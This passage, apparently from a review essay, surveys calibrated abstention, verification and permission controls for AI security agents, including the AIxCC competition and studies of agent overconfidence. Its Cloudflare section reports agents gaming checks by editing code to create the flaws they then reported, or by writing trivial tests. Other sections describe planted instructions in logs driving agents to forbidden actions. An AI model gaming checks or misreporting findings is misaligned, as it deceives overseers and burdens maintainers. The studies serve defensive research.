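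*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) solves this with confidence intervals. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the accepted calibration cases and the errors among them, and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It then chooses the loosest threshold for which this upper bound is within the limit. If there isn't one, it reports that the limit is unattainable.

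Suppose an agent would act on 300 calibration cases at some threshold and be wrong on 6 of them, or 2%. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple general-purpose bound, gives the upper limit as

errors / n + √(log(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of accepted cases and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. With δ = 0.05, that is 9.1%, too high for a 5% limit. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is exact for counts of right and wrong, gives 3.9%, so the threshold passes.

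Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Dong and Shinnou's proof therefore requires a list of K thresholds fixed in advance, each tested with δ/K in place of δ. With 20 thresholds, the exact bound in the example rises to about 5.5% and the threshold fails. In their experiments, however, they tried every calibration score as a threshold and used the full δ each time, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their results.

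Those results come from general question answering, with seven language models and 100 random splits of the data. On one set of trivia questions, OpenChat-3.5 was wrong 11.8% of the time. With the exact interval and a 5% limit, it answered 67.0% of the questions and was wrong on 3.9% of those. With Hoeffding's bound, there was never an acceptable threshold at 5% for six of the seven models. A firm with few labelled cases should therefore use the exact interval, and may still be unable to certify the limit it wants.

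Another line of work aims for a limit on selective error that holds on average over calibration sets. *LEC* (2025) expresses this limit as a condition on a total score. With a 20% limit, each right action adds 0.2 to the score and each wrong action subtracts 0.8. Selective error is within the limit if the expected score is at least zero. The method uses the loosest threshold that gives a score of at least 1 on the calibration set.

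In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove that choosing the loosest threshold that passes isn't safe, because it favours thresholds that passed by luck. In their counterexample, with 25 calibration cases and a 20% limit, the true selective error is 20.8%.

Their correction uses separate data to find a cautious threshold, called an anchor, that is well within the limit. The agent may then go beyond the anchor, but only as far as the anchor's margin would cover if every additional action were wrong. Suppose the anchor accepts 500 of 1,000 cases and 20 of those are wrong. The balance is 480 × 0.2 − 20 × 0.8 = 80, which is enough to pay for 100 more wrong actions at 0.8 each. In that worst case, the agent would be wrong on 120 of 600 actions, exactly 20%. (The real calculation also allows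 for chance variation in the sample.)

The correction can greatly reduce the share of questions accepted. On a set of common-sense questions with a 20% error limit, the uncorrected method with Qwen2.5-32B accepted nearly everything and was wrong on 16.0%, which was already within the limit. The two versions of the correction accepted 74.5% and 77.5% of questions, up from 67.3% at the anchor, with selective errors of 7.0% and 7.8%. On trivia questions, one version accepted nothing for any of the four models tested.

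An older method, Learn then Test, also accepted more cases than the better version in 51 of 60 comparisons. It tests thresholds much as Dong and Shinnou do, and its guarantee applies with high confidence to the specific threshold the firm will use. For a firm that calibrates once and then lets the agent act for months, this is better than a guarantee that averages over calibration sets.

### Limits for a whole investigation

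These guarantees apply to one decision at a time, but an agent makes many. If each of K steps drops the right answer with probability at most α, the chance of an error somewhere in the investigation can be as high as Kα. The standard remedy is to divide the overall limit equally among the K steps. For ten steps and an overall limit of 5%, each step's limit is 0.5%, which requires at least 199 labelled cases per step and makes the agent decline many more cases.

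In a companion paper, *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), Li tested this remedy on a two-step system that first classifies traffic and then names the variant of the attack. The overall limit was 10%, and both steps kept the right answer in 92.7% of runs on average. If the firm can calibrate all the steps together, it can waste less of its limit by scoring each past run by its worst step and applying split conformal prediction once. Li recommends that approach where possible, but it may not be possible when the steps come from different vendors who reveal only whether each step passed.

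### Conformal rules against simple thresholds

The fullest comparison with simple thresholds comes from outside security. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three language models debate multiple-choice questions in eight subjects over four rounds. Each model gave a probability for each of ten options. The researchers averaged these probabilities and applied split conformal prediction with a 5% limit. By the end, all three models agreed on a wrong answer to 586 of the 4,158 test questions. The table shows how often each rule sent these questions to a person, and how often it needlessly sent questions on which all three models agreed on the right answer.

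| Rule for acting | Wrong consensus sent to a person | Right consensus sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| One answer left in the conformal set | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Average probability of at least 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Tuned threshold on the top probability | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Tuned threshold on entropy | 80.0% | 35.1% |

The conformal rule was slightly better than both tuned thresholds on both counts. Compared with the fixed threshold of 0.95, which needs no calibration data, it caught about 15 more errors but sent about 175 more right answers to a person, or roughly 13 extra reviews for each extra error caught. In the earlier example, a missed attack was as bad as 50 reviews and a wrong isolation as bad as 10, so the extra reviews would be worthwhile for preventing missed attacks but not wrong isolations.

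The results also varied a lot by subject. In mathematics, the conformal rule flagged only 11% of the wrong unanimous answers, compared with 60% for the fixed threshold. The models got about 94% of the mathematics questions right, so the conformal rule could stay close to a 5% limit without declining many questions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the conformal rule doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than simple thresholds do. It does add a guarantee about the sets and a shortlist of plausible answers for the reviewer. The guarantee doesn't cover how often the system is right when it acts. It also doesn't cover a system that stops at the first round with only one answer left, because the data then determine when it stops. A security agent that keeps searching logs until one explanation remains would have the same problem.

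Very strict limits made the method almost useless. At a 1% limit, the threshold depends on the worst 1% of calibration cases, in which the models were confidently wrong and gave the right answer almost no probability. A threshold low enough to include the right answer in those cases also kept nearly every option in the others. For law questions, the method kept an average of 9.2 of the ten options after the debate and never narrowed a question down to one.

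## The case for testing findings and restricting actions instead

Cost-based thresholds and statistical limits both start from a score the agent produces. Supporters of the third view would instead test the agent's claims wherever they can, and decide whether to permit a harmful action based on its type, however confident the agent is.

Suppose an agent reports, with 0.95 confidence, that a program crashes when it opens a certain malformed file. Anyone can check this by opening the file in the program. A crash confirms the flaw regardless of the agent's confidence, and if there is no crash, a confidence of 0.95 doesn't justify contacting the developers. The test needs no calibration set and doesn't assume that new cases resemble old ones.

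### Proof by crashing input

The largest trial of this idea was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final using the organisers' records and the teams' code. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours on real C and Java projects. The scored projects contained 63 known flaws, most of them planted by the organisers.

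To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the software crash. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which describes the system that came fourth, defines a proof as a small program that feeds input to the software, a sanitizer (a tool that stops the software when it does something unsafe, such as reading outside its own memory), and the input itself. The proof is valid if the input sets off the sanitizer. Systems earned nothing for a crash that the organisers couldn't reproduce.

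A valid patch had to compile, pass the project's own tests and stop every known crash from the flaw, including crashes found by rival teams. In one example from the scoring guide by AIxCC (2025), a flaw has five crashing inputs, which came from three teams and the author of the challenge. A patch has to stop all five, even if the system that wrote it has seen only one. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025), a post by one of the finalists, explains that this rule rewards patches that fix the cause of a flaw over patches that filter out one input.

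### A penalty for wrong submissions

A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline. The organisers then multiplied each system's total for a project by an accuracy multiplier, which AIxCC defines as

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of the system's submissions on that project that were accurate. If half were wrong, the multiplier was 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, so the system lost about 6% of its points. With one submission in ten wrong, it lost only 0.01%, and with three in four wrong, 32%. Duplicate patches counted as wrong submissions, but duplicate crashing inputs didn't.

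The formula penalized an occasional wrong guess only slightly. Suppose a system has made five accurate submissions on a project, worth 20 points, and no wrong ones. Just before the deadline, it could submit an unproven patch that would earn 3 points if right. A wrong patch would reduce r to 5/6 and lower the score by 0.015 points, so the guess is worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.5% chance of being right. If the system had also made ten wrong submissions, the guess would need more than about a 13% chance.

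Most teams were far more cautious than this arithmetic required. Four of the seven systems wrote patches only in response to a crash they had found. The other three also tried to patch suspected flaws without proof, but they held those patches back:

| Team | When it submitted a patch without proof |
|---|---|
| Theori | After at least 45 minutes, depending on how well its proven patches had done |
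| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | After half the time had passed, and at most three per task |
| Lacrosse | 30 minutes before the deadline |

Waiting gave a system time to find a proof but reduced the points it could earn. At the halfway mark, a correct patch was worth 4.5 points instead of 6.

The penalty for duplicates also changed how teams worked. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas (2025) recalls that the team 42-b3yond-6ug added two components to detect duplicates shortly before the final. These components tested each patch against the crashing inputs for other suspected flaws. If two patches each stopped the crashes the other was meant to fix, the system treated them as fixes for the same flaw and submitted only one.

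Only 32% of Theori's patches and 23% of Fuzzing Brain's counted as accurate. Theori lost 16.3 points to the multiplier and finished third, 8.7 points behind a team it would otherwise have beaten. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the invalid patches came in bursts on one or two projects, probably because parallel processes produced patches without checking enough for duplicates. Both teams also submitted patches without proof, but that may not be why their accuracy was low.

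Some unproven patches were valuable. At the final, AIxCC announced that the systems had patched 11 real-world flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, all in Java projects. Three were patched without a proof, so a strict rule of "no crash, no patch" would have excluded them.

Confidence was still useful earlier in the process. Theori's system used token probabilities to help sort promising suspicions from weak ones, and two other teams ranked suspicions by weighted votes among tools and models. A bad score at that stage wastes testing time or causes the system to miss a flaw, but it doesn't by itself result in a false report to developers.

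### Trying to disprove a finding

False reports have become a serious burden on open-source maintainers. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, notes that the curl project ended its bug bounty after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Agarwal proposes having agents try to disprove each finding before anyone reports it.

In the first stage, one agent argues that the flaw is real and two try to refute it. The challengers see only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning can't influence them. Findings that survive go to a larger panel of two advocates and three challengers. The next stage tests the finding by running code, and in the last stage a model from another developer critiques it independently.

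Agarwal worked alone for 31 days on seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. The process rejected about 79% of about 171 suspected security flaws. It also rejected 25 of 30 on two later targets, which were examined after the procedure was settled. These rates don't measure accuracy, since a process that rejected everything would score 100%. Acceptance by outsiders is better evidence, and four of the flaws received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, while maintainers merged eight other security-related fixes.

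Agarwal used more than 80 agents on the encryption library OpenSSL, and ten reviewers unanimously confirmed a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt messages by watching how software responds to altered ones. Another agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The responses that an attacker would have to tell apart were identical, so the flaw didn't exist. All the reviewers had made the same false assumption about what valid padding reveals. As with the repeated votes described earlier, adding more reviewers of the same kind could not expose an error they shared. Agarwal then made the test stage mandatory.

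Reviewers can also unanimously reject a real flaw. They rejected one in the colour-management library lcms2 because the smallest file that could trigger it seemed to be 174 megabytes, too large for a plausible attack. An agent with a different assignment later found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered it, and the flaw received a CVE number. Agarwal didn't measure how many other real flaws the process rejected.

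Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a similar process on a much larger scale, covering more than 100 of the company's own code repositories. An agent that reports a flaw must first state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses. It must also supply a working demonstration that runs on the original code, or Cloudflare treats the finding as fake. A separate agent, which cannot report findings of its own, then tries to disprove the finding.

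Cloudflare introduced these rules because agents had cheated on simpler checks. Some edited the source code until their attack worked, then reported the flaw they had created. Others wrote tests that proved only the obvious, for example that a function meant to execute commands does so.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | about 12,057 |
| In the shared system, with findings from another scanner | 13,841 |
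| Left after removing duplicates, misdirected findings and low risks | 7,245 |

The drop from 20,799 to 12,057 includes duplicates and findings that needed manual reproduction, as well as false alarms. Cloudflare doesn't report how many of the last 7,245 were real. It also declines to estimate how many flaws the process misses, since nobody has a complete list, and repeated scans keep finding new ones.

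Cloudflare tests patches as well. The demonstration must expose the flaw before the patch and fail to afterwards. Even then, the agent can't merge its own patch. A person has to review it, because models left to patch freely tend to break unrelated features.

Gathering more evidence can help even without a decisive test. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had agents review alerts from conventional code scanners, which often flag harmless code. In one example, a program stores a user's text under one label and a fixed, safe value under another, then runs a command using the safe value. Two scanners raised an alert because they didn't track which label the program had read, but an agent can tell by reading the code.

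On a benchmark of 2,740 small Java programs, at least one of four scanners flagged more than 92% of the harmless ones. The best combination of agent and model reduced this to 6.3%. On alerts from real C and C++ projects, an agent that could open other files and investigate in several steps recognized 95.5% of the false alarms, compared with 36.4% for the same model asked once. Those percentages match 21 and 8 out of 22, so the test may have included only 22 false alarms.

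The benefit of using an agent depended on the model. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 did at least as well as a single prompt, while DeepSeek Chat did best without an agent. The most aggressive filters also dismissed some real flaws. These agents gave verdicts after reading code and didn't have to demonstrate an attack, so their results support gathering evidence more than they support testing.

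### Permission by type of action

A firm can run a file to check whether it causes a crash, but it can't test isolating a machine in the same way. For actions like this, supporters of the third view rely on limits that the agent can't change.

The case against relying on confidence is strongest for the most harmful actions. In the earlier example, the agent needed a probability of 0.995 to isolate a hospital's only scheduling server. To be 95% confident that such isolations are wrong at most 0.5% of the time, the hospital would need about 600 comparable isolations without a mistake, which is more than it will ever have. An attacker who can write to the logs the agent reads may also be able to raise the agent's confidence.

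A fixed limit bounds the damage in both situations. If the agent can isolate at most five laptops an hour, and each wrong isolation costs 20, then its wrong isolations cost at most 100 an hour, even if an attacker controls every decision. A firm's rules might look like this:

| Action | Effect of a mistake | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs | None on the systems searched | Automatic |
| Isolate a laptop for one hour | One person stops work, then the isolation ends | Automatic, up to five an hour |
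| Isolate the scheduling server | Easy to undo, but patients may miss care meanwhile | Human approval |
| Erase a laptop | Permanent loss of data | Human approval |

The scheduling server shows that reversibility alone is a poor guide, because an action that is easy to undo can still do serious harm before anyone undoes it.

*Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026) proposes a program called Agent-Lock that sits between the agent and its tools. It blocks every disruptive action against the most critical machines and treats any machine missing from the firm's inventory as critical. It allows low-risk, reversible actions automatically and sends ambiguous or high-impact ones to a person. More than three medium-risk actions within a minute also trigger a review, because small actions can add up to a large disruption.

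Addington tested part of the system on 50 synthetic incidents, running each five times. An unguarded agent took a wrong or destructive action in 14% of runs on harmless incidents and in 22% of runs on incidents with misleading logs or instructions planted by an attacker. With Agent-Lock, the agent took no such actions, but Agent-Lock also blocked 6% of the valid responses to real threats. Addington also proves that the agent can't disrupt a critical machine if certain assumptions hold, including that the inventory labels critical machines correctly.

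Patel's Guarded Incident Response Agent (GIRA), a similar design, separates proposing an action from authorising it. Each proposed action must pass five checks, which cover the firm's rules, the format of the request, the risk of the action, signs of planted instructions and the need for human approval. Risk depends on the type of action. Reading cached data scores 0, restarting a machine scores 7 and deleting customer data in bulk scores 10.

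*Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* reports 2,250 simulated runs of the design on five incidents. Without the checks, 64% of planted instructions led to a forbidden action. With all of them, none did, and a measure of how much of the system the agent's actions affected fell from 0.736 to 0.145. Checking only the rules and the format still let 4% of planted instructions through. The full set of checks roughly doubled the number of steps needed to bring an incident under control, from 2.4 to 4.7. These runs used a mock planner instead of a language model, so they test the checks but don't show how well a real agent would work within them.

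*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) gives each of its language-model agents a manifest, a file that lists the actions the agent may request. The agent investigates and submits a report in a fixed format. Ordinary software outside the model then carries out the requested action only if the report's format is correct and the action is on the list.

The test consisted of 18 trials of one simulated attack on a small company network, using two agents and three models. In 13 trials, the agent blocked the attacker's connection 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt, and no files were stolen. In four trials, the software rejected the agent's report because its format was wrong, and in one the agent decided not to act. In all five, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files.

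A strict check can therefore let an attack continue. In one failed trial, the agent produced eight correctly formatted reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final message, so the software did nothing. Barbieri and colleagues defend the strict check, arguing that the agent might have revised its conclusion after an earlier report. Every trial included an attack, so the study doesn't show how often these agents would block harmless traffic.

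### What tests and limits leave undecided

Supporters of confidence scores and statistical limits reply that many defensive judgements, such as whether the accountant's 3 a.m. login is an attack, have no decisive test. The agent could message the accountant, but the accountant may be asleep, or a thief with access to the account could answer instead. After every available check, somebody still has to judge how likely an attack is.

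In one AIxCC task, systems received 13 reports of possible flaws, eight real and five false, and had to say which were which. A matching crash can show that a report is real, but failing to find a crash doesn't show that it is false. Three teams relied mainly on matching crashes. One classified a single report and another classified seven, all correctly. The third classified eight and got two wrong. None of the three correctly identified a false report.

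Two teams that relied on a language model's judgement got 10 and 9 of the 13 reports right, only slightly better than the eight they would have got right by calling every report real. In this small sample, testing gave mostly reliable answers about some of the reports, while judgement gave less reliable answers about all of them. A firm choosing between the two has to decide how often to decline to answer, just as it does when setting a confidence threshold.

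Bad work can also pass tests. Zhang and colleagues gave two patching agents the crashing inputs for the competition's flaws and checked that each patch compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Experts reviewed the patches that passed and judged 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent (46%) to be wrong. Some patches for endless loops only limited the number of repetitions. A patch for an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

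In this study, a Claude Code patch that passed every test had only a 62% chance of being correct. Someone who favours cost-based thresholds would treat the passed tests as strong evidence, then ask whether 62% is high enough to act on. The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Supporters of testing can answer that better tests would close much of this gap. At the final, where patches had to stop every team's crashing inputs, between 16% and 21% of the patches from the top two teams were wrong. The more accurate teams generally tested each patch on several crashing inputs, ran many new inputs through the patched program, or had a model review the result. But a test can also reject a valid finding. One flaw in the Linux component systemd caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded valid proofs.

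Limits on actions don't determine which permitted action is right. In one PocketAgents trial, the compromised machine was exchanging harmless monitoring data and the attacker's commands with the same address, through different ports. The manifest allowed the agent to block a connection but didn't specify which one. The agent chose correctly by checking which program was using each port. If it had chosen the monitoring connection, its request would still have had the right format and named a permitted action.

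Limits based on how disruptive an action is can also miss the most common serious error in alert triage, which is dismissing a real attack. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often did this. Closing an alert disrupts nobody's work because it doesn't isolate a machine or change an account, so a rule based only on disruption would allow it automatically. A firm could require approval for every closure, but its analysts would then have to review the whole queue. To let the agent close some alerts unattended, the firm needs to know which of those decisions are likely to be wrong.

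## Does confidence predict when AI agents fail?

Supporters of cost-based thresholds would use an agent's confidence to find decisions that are likely to be wrong, but supporters of testing doubt that confidence is a good enough guide. Most of the evidence comes from agents that write code, answer questions, shop online or do chores in a simulated house. None of these is a security task, so the results may not apply to security agents.

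### From single steps to a whole run

Suppose the agent takes 20 steps to investigate the accountant's login and gets each one right with probability 0.98. If errors are independent, it gets all 20 right in 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of runs. If errors always occur together in the same 2% of runs, it gets all 20 right in 98% of runs. If no run contains more than one error, 40% of runs contain an error and 60% are fully correct. As in the earlier coin-toss example, 98% confidence in each step would be calibrated in all three cases.

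The correct calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(all T steps right) = Π P(step t right | all earlier steps right).

In a study of uncertainty in agents, Lin and colleagues compared an agent's chance of getting every step right with the product of its average success rates at each step. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and counted a step as right if it took the agent no further from its goal. For an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, the product over the first 20 steps was 49%, but the true chance of getting all 20 right was 62%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. The product was too low because errors tended to occur together.

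Overconfidence has the opposite effect, which can be much larger. If an agent reports 0.99 confidence on steps it gets right 95% of the time, multiplying its confidence over 20 steps gives an 82% chance that all of them are right. The true chance is 36% if errors are independent. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.20 on single answers to 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains. In the one set of chains with measurably linked errors, compounded overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the links between errors.

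An agent can also recover from a wrong step, in which case neither product gives the chance that the task succeeds. Asking the agent for that chance directly makes more sense.

### Stated confidence during a run

An agent's forecasts are calibrated for whole runs if, at every step t,

P(task succeeds | forecast at step t = p) = p.

Lin and colleagues also define a simpler measure, checkpoint calibration error. It is the usual expected calibration error, computed over the forecasts from all steps of all runs, with each forecast compared with the final outcome of its run. It can hide errors because forecasts that are too low early in a run can cancel out forecasts that are too high later.

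The study tested four models. Two answered the same 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, with at most six steps per question. The other two did household tasks in ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps per task. The table shows the average forecast minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence. It also compares the forecasts with a baseline that uses only the step number.

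| Model and task | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps | AUROC, forecast | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −0.10 | +0.29 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +0.25 | +0.61 | Significantly above baseline | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | −0.12 | +0.42 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | +0.30 | +0.83 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs, when a wrong action may be imminent. Qwen2.5-32B's checkpoint calibration error was only 0.125 because it averaged over errors in opposite directions. Isotonic regression reduced that figure to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%), but its checkpoint calibration error was about twice as large (0.248).

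The agent's forecasts did not consistently rank outcomes better than the step number did. They did better for Gemini, much worse on the household tasks, and slightly better for Qwen2.5-32B, though that last difference could be due to chance. The step number predicts well on household tasks because successful runs end early. Runs on the easiest type of task averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 46 steps and 14% for the hardest type.

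A step counter would still be a poor monitor, because it gives every run at step 10 the same score. Its high AUROC comes from comparing early steps with late ones. Such comparisons may also partly explain why Llama's AUROC was 0.29, which is worse than chance, since Llama's forecasts rose during long runs while the probability of success fell. Llama might still be able to tell which of two runs at the same step is going better.

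Recalibrating Llama's forecasts reduced the checkpoint error to less than 0.001, but only by making them nearly constant. Their Brier score was then 0.098, the same as for an agent that always reported the average.

### Asking before, during and after the work

Coding agents are similarly overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 software tasks. For each task, a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. This second agent could read the code but not run the tests.

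| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Showing the models the finished patch didn't help them recognize failures and may have made them slightly worse at it, perhaps because a wrong patch can still look plausible. But with 100 tasks, the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. The models are also about a year old.

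Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% at the three-quarter mark. It fell by 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed. An operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many that would have succeeded.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered its forecasts. In one case, a patch that ultimately failed added a field to a list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being right, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that a later part of the program would still leave the field out.

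For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug hunt lowered forecasts by the same amount for good and bad patches. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of the ordinary forecasts from 0.42 to 0.01, while the error with the bug hunt was 0.30. Neither method improved the ranking. For the other two models, the bug hunt lowered forecasts more for bad patches than for good ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

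Combining the three models would not have solved the problem. In 87% of cases, they all agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Using features of the whole run

An operator can calculate a forecast from a record of the run instead of asking the agent for one. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) does this with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It reduces the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote at each step to 48 features, such as how uncertain the model was at the first and last steps, how much its confidence varied within a step, and how its confidence changed between steps. A logistic regression fitted on past runs with known outcomes turns these features into a probability of success.

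The method was tested on eight benchmarks. For three of them, the table compares the agent's stated confidence with a version of the method that selects the most useful features.

| Benchmark | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, whole run | AUROC, stated | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, factual questions | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
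| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The method ranked runs noticeably better on the first two benchmarks. On the third, it mostly improved calibration, but the comparison was tilted in its favor because the strongest simple alternative used temperature scaling, which can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it. The agent probably failed most of these questions, so Platt scaling on a single score might also have removed much of the calibration error.

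The features of a run that best predicted failure varied with the task. On GPQA, most of the useful information came from the first and last steps, while on SimpleQA it was spread more evenly over the run.

The fitted model worked on similar tasks but not always on different ones. A model fitted on SimpleQA did about as well on HotpotQA as one fitted on HotpotQA. When the researchers applied a model fitted on multiple-choice questions to Humanity's Last Exam, AUROC stayed at 0.64, but the calibration error rose from 0.031 to 0.504. The model still ranked the runs as well as before, but its probabilities were too inaccurate to use. A firm that moves such a model to a new kind of alert will probably need to refit it on labelled cases.

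They also fitted a general version on seven of the benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve planning and tool use. The general version had a lower calibration error than a model fitted on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but it was worse at ranking runs (AUROC of 0.65 against 0.69).

### Difficult tasks and failing attempts

An agent can achieve a high AUROC by recognizing which tasks are difficult, even if it doesn't notice when an attempt goes wrong. Suppose an agent investigates an easy alert ten times and succeeds nine times, then investigates a hard one ten times and succeeds once. If it always reports 0.9 confidence for the easy alert and 0.1 for the hard one, it is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.90, but its confidence doesn't show which attempt at the easy alert failed.

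*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separated these two abilities. Hathidara trained an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence at every step, and rewarded it more when that confidence had a lower Brier score against the run's final outcome. The agent therefore earns the highest average reward by reporting its true chance of success. Hathidara tested four versions of this reward on ALFWorld, each with an extra term to keep the confidence scores from bunching together.

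| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| AUROC between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Success among the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 56–66% |

Training made the agent's confidence a better predictor of failure, but its task completion rate stayed at about 20%. Much of the fall in calibration error came from the agent learning to report low confidence in general, but that doesn't explain the better AUROC or the higher success rate among its most confident steps.

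The improvement came from recognizing difficult tasks sooner. AUROC at the first step, before the agent had received any response from the simulation, rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task didn't measurably improve. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, that ability improved by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run.

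*Continue or Restart?* (2026), a much larger study of coding agents, found even less evidence that failures within a task can be predicted early. It drew on 147,002 recorded runs and tested several monitors, including one based on a small language model. Early in a run, none of them distinguished failing from successful attempts at the same task much better than chance (AUROCs of about 0.50).

Recognizing hard tasks is still useful for deciding what to delegate. A security agent with this ability could decline a difficult type of alert before investigating it. The ability would be less useful for finding the one investigation in ten that fails on a type of alert the agent usually handles well.

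### Whether confidence affects the decision to decline

An agent also has to use its confidence when deciding whether to decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this by changing a model's internal activity. The tests used single multiple-choice questions with an added option to decline, and didn't involve tools or long runs.

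The researchers recorded the activity of Gemma 3 27B on questions it answered with high confidence and with low confidence, and averaged each set. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages in the model's activity while it was given 500 other questions. Without this change, the model declined 28% of the questions. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

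A statistical analysis attributed about 67% of the effect to changes in the model's confidence in the available options, and about 26% to changes in how readily it declined at a given level of confidence. This is good evidence that a model's internal confidence helps determine whether it declines.

The signal was much worse at predicting whether answers were correct. The model got 53.7% of its answers right when it declined 7.0% of questions, and 59.2% when it declined 66.5%. Declining more questions prevented many wrong answers, but mostly because the model gave fewer answers. Without steering, Gemma's confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62.

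The study also shows why a firm shouldn't rely on a threshold written into a prompt. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to decline whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. According to their fitted model, GPT-4o declined half the time when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, although it should have answered every time. The same instruction had almost no effect on Gemma until the researchers reworded it. A program outside the language model can compare the confidence score with the threshold exactly.

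### Updating calibration during use

If confidence becomes miscalibrated as the work changes, the operator can keep correcting it. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, describes a method that does this without a separate calibration set. For each model, it sorts stated confidence into three bands and keeps a running average of accuracy and of stated confidence in each. It then multiplies each new score by the ratio of the two:

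corrected confidence = stated confidence × (recent accuracy / recent average confidence).

If a model has recently averaged 0.90 confidence and 60% accuracy in the top confidence band, the method adjusts a new score of 0.90 to 0.60. Recent answers count more, so the adjustment in each band is effectively based on about the last 25 answers. When a band has few answers, the method also uses the model's results in the other bands.

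Armstrong proves that a running accuracy estimate is biased if it falls faster after a mistake than it rises after a success. For example, if the update after each mistake is twice as strong, a model that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right only about 82% of the time.

Armstrong tested MARGIN on nine models that moved from simple programming problems to much harder ones. Uncorrected confidence had a calibration error of 0.67 on the harder problems. MARGIN reduced it to 0.13, while a Platt curve that also updated after every answer reached 0.15. But when the methods started on the harder problems with no history, the updating Platt curve and three others did better than MARGIN.

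MARGIN corrects each model's confidence separately, so it can also improve the ranking of answers from different models. In a larger test with 18 models, Armstrong compared pairs of answers to the same hard problem, one right and one wrong. The more confident model was right 42% of the time before correction and 63% afterwards. A firm with a single agent would not get this benefit, because it has no differences between models to correct.

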